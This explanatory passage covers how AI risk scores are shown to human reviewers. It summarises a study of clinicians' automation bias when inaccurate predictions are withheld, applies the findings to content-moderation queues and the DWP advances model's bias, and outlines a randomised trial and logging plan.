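If scores are unreliable only for certain items, the tool can hide the scores for those items and leave the rest of the display unchanged. This seems safe if reviewers who see no score behave as they would without a model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

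The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. The clinicians rated how likely each condition was and chose treatments. An AI model gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the condition was likely.

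Every clinician did three cases without AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to a version that withheld the inaccurate ones. In place of a withheld score, the second group saw the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, they had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by comparing them with diagnoses from at least four physicians. They selected 28 of the 135 predictions and included some correct ones, about one in ten, to imitate an imperfect filter. The table gives results for these 28 predictions only.

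| | No AI | Inaccurate predictions shown | Inaccurate predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Showing clinicians inaccurate predictions made both unneeded treatment and missed treatment more common. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, a statistically significant increase from 31% without AI. Overall accuracy also remained lower, at 55% compared with 62% without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

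Withholding therefore increased false negatives only compared with having no AI. Clinicians who saw the inaccurate predictions missed almost as many conditions (41%) as those whose tool withheld its prediction. On these results, a hospital that already shows every prediction would reduce overtreatment by withholding the inaccurate ones, and undertreatment would stay about the same. Introducing a tool that sometimes withholds its prediction would make undertreatment worse at a hospital that has no AI.

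The comparison with no AI is also the weaker of the two, because the cases without AI always came first and tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Random assignment protects the comparison between the two AI groups, but Jabbour and colleagues tested each group only against the cases without AI. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, with no real patients at risk.

Clinicians may have taken "defers to you" to mean that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding. They also rated cases as slightly harder when the tool withheld predictions. Another possible explanation is that they thought more readily of the conditions whose scores were still on the screen. A moderation tool with separate scores for spam, harassment and threats could have the same effect. If it hides an unreliable threat score but shows a high spam score, a reviewer may remove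 the post as spam without considering whether it is a threat.

Experience with such tools might reduce this effect. False negatives rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Among all physicians, false negatives rose by 11 points, about the same as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

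In a review queue, withholding an item's score can also mean that no one opens the item. Suppose 100 of the flagged posts in the worked example are in a language the model handles badly, and only 15 of those 100 are harmful.

| Display for the 100 posts | Opened | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange flag, as now | 90 | 12 | 8 |
| Plain line among unflagged posts | 5 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
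| No score, but reviewers open every post | 100 | 12 | 3 |

The last row has a better result than the first but requires ten extra openings. If the missing score reassured reviewers as much as it seems to have reassured the clinicians, they would catch about 10 instead of 12. The platform should therefore send these posts to reviewers by a separate route and make sure filters don't drop posts with no visible score.

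Unlike Jabbour and colleagues, a real platform doesn't know in advance which scores are wrong. It can withhold scores for a whole category where blind labels show that the model does badly, or for items where the model's confidence is low. Either rule will hide some correct scores. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on 46 of the 122 questions where its confidence was low. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46. On the other 76, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. The paper calls this pattern overreliance, though people didn't do worse on the questions the AI got wrong.

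Another option is to hide the verdict and show the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this on fact-checking questions where the AI was unsure. Showing raters a list of evidence with search results and no verdict was the only form of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. A moderation tool could show a suspicious link or an account's near-identical posts without a score. Evidence takes longer to read than a colour, and badly chosen evidence could mislead reviewers as a wrong score does.

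### When the model itself is wrong

Suppose a model gives posts in one dialect scores that are 0.2 too high. A post with a 30% chance of being harmful then gets the same score, 0.50, as a post in the standard language with a 50% chance. Any display based on that score will give both posts the same colour, shade or queue position. Withholding scores can limit the damage for one group, but if errors are widespread, the platform needs a better model.

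DWP found an error of this kind in its advances model. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model referred each group with how often caseworkers then refused the advance. The model referred claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were also more likely to be correct. It also referred claimants aged 45 and over more often, but their referrals were less likely to be correct. Non-UK nationals were referred more often than UK nationals, though caseworkers refused the same share of referrals in both groups.

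Caseworkers already worked without seeing a risk rating, so DWP had no colour or number to change. It decided to retrain the model, but its December 2025 record of the tool gives no figures on whether retraining narrowed the gaps.

Retraining requires new blind labels, since a model trained on past removals would learn the errors that the old display caused. The team must also reset its thresholds and colour bands, because a score of 0.50 from the new model may not mean what it did before.

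### A test plan

Suppose the platform wants to test the two-colour display, which adds a paler colour for 1,000 posts just below the threshold. In the earlier calculation, this display raised the number of harmful posts caught from 247 to 292.

The primary measure should be the number of harmful posts caught per shift, confirmed by blind labels. Counting removals isn't enough, because a rise from 328 to 340 could mean 12 more catches or 12 more mistakes. If the platform assigns displays to shifts at random, reviewers will receive about the same number of harmful posts with each display, so if they catch more with one, they also miss fewer. The team therefore needs blind labels only for the posts that reviewers acted on, which is about 330 of the 10,000 in each batch with the present display and perhaps 375 to 400 with the new one.

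The plan also needs a limit on wrongful sanctions. Reviewers now sanction about 81 harmless posts. Adding the second, paler colour would raise this to about 83 if reviewers judged the paler posts as they now judge unflagged ones, or to about 102 if they treated the paler colour as a full flag. A limit of 90 would distinguish between these outcomes.

To hold capacity fixed, the team should give both displays the same staff hours, not the same number of openings. If one display slows reviewers down, they will get through fewer posts in a day, but a comparison per opening would not show this.

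**Groups and score bands.** An average can hide a loss among low-scoring posts or new accounts, so the team should report results for each band and group. It should name the most important comparisons in advance, because testing many results makes a false positive more likely. Four bands and three groups give 12 results, and if the display has no effect, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 12 independent tests will look significant at the 5% level. DWP also sets a minimum size, calling a difference between groups notable only if the ratio of their rates is below 0.80 or above 1.25. Of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, DWP could analyse only age, because it lacked enough data on the others. A platform should check before the trial begins that it has enough data on each group.

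**The stopping rule** should fix the number of shifts in advance, using the sample-size formula and the design effect. If a team tests the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, its chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Interim checks should therefore require much stronger evidence, such as a p-value below 0.001. The team also needs a separate safety rule, such as stopping at once if a credible threat that the old display would have flagged goes unopened under the new one.

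If the trial finds no gain, the problem may be the display rather than the model. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a null result sometimes means only that a tool delivers its help badly. The log of openings would show whether reviewers noticed the paler colour.

The team must keep the model and thresholds fixed during the trial, and should repeat the trial whenever the model, the thresholds or the workload changes. For example, on a day when reviewers can open only 900 posts, they would have no time for the paler ones, so the second colour would add nothing.

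### Logs to keep

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Each item's score when it reached reviewers, even if hidden | Comparing items in the same score band |
| Model version, threshold, display rule and outages, with dates | Knowing what reviewers could see at the time |
| Display assigned and display shown | Finding faults in the random assignment |
| Rank of every item, including unopened ones | Measuring attention |
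| Opening time, first judgement, final action and reviewer | Separating attention, judgement and copying |
| Random places, with each item's chance of selection | Weighting the estimates |
| Blind labels, and what the labeller could see | Measuring model error separately |
| Author's group, where the law allows | Comparing groups |
| Staff hours and incoming items per shift | Holding capacity fixed |

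The platform also has to keep a copy of each sampled post as reviewers saw it. Authors can edit or delete their posts, and a labeller who sees a later version may be judging something different.
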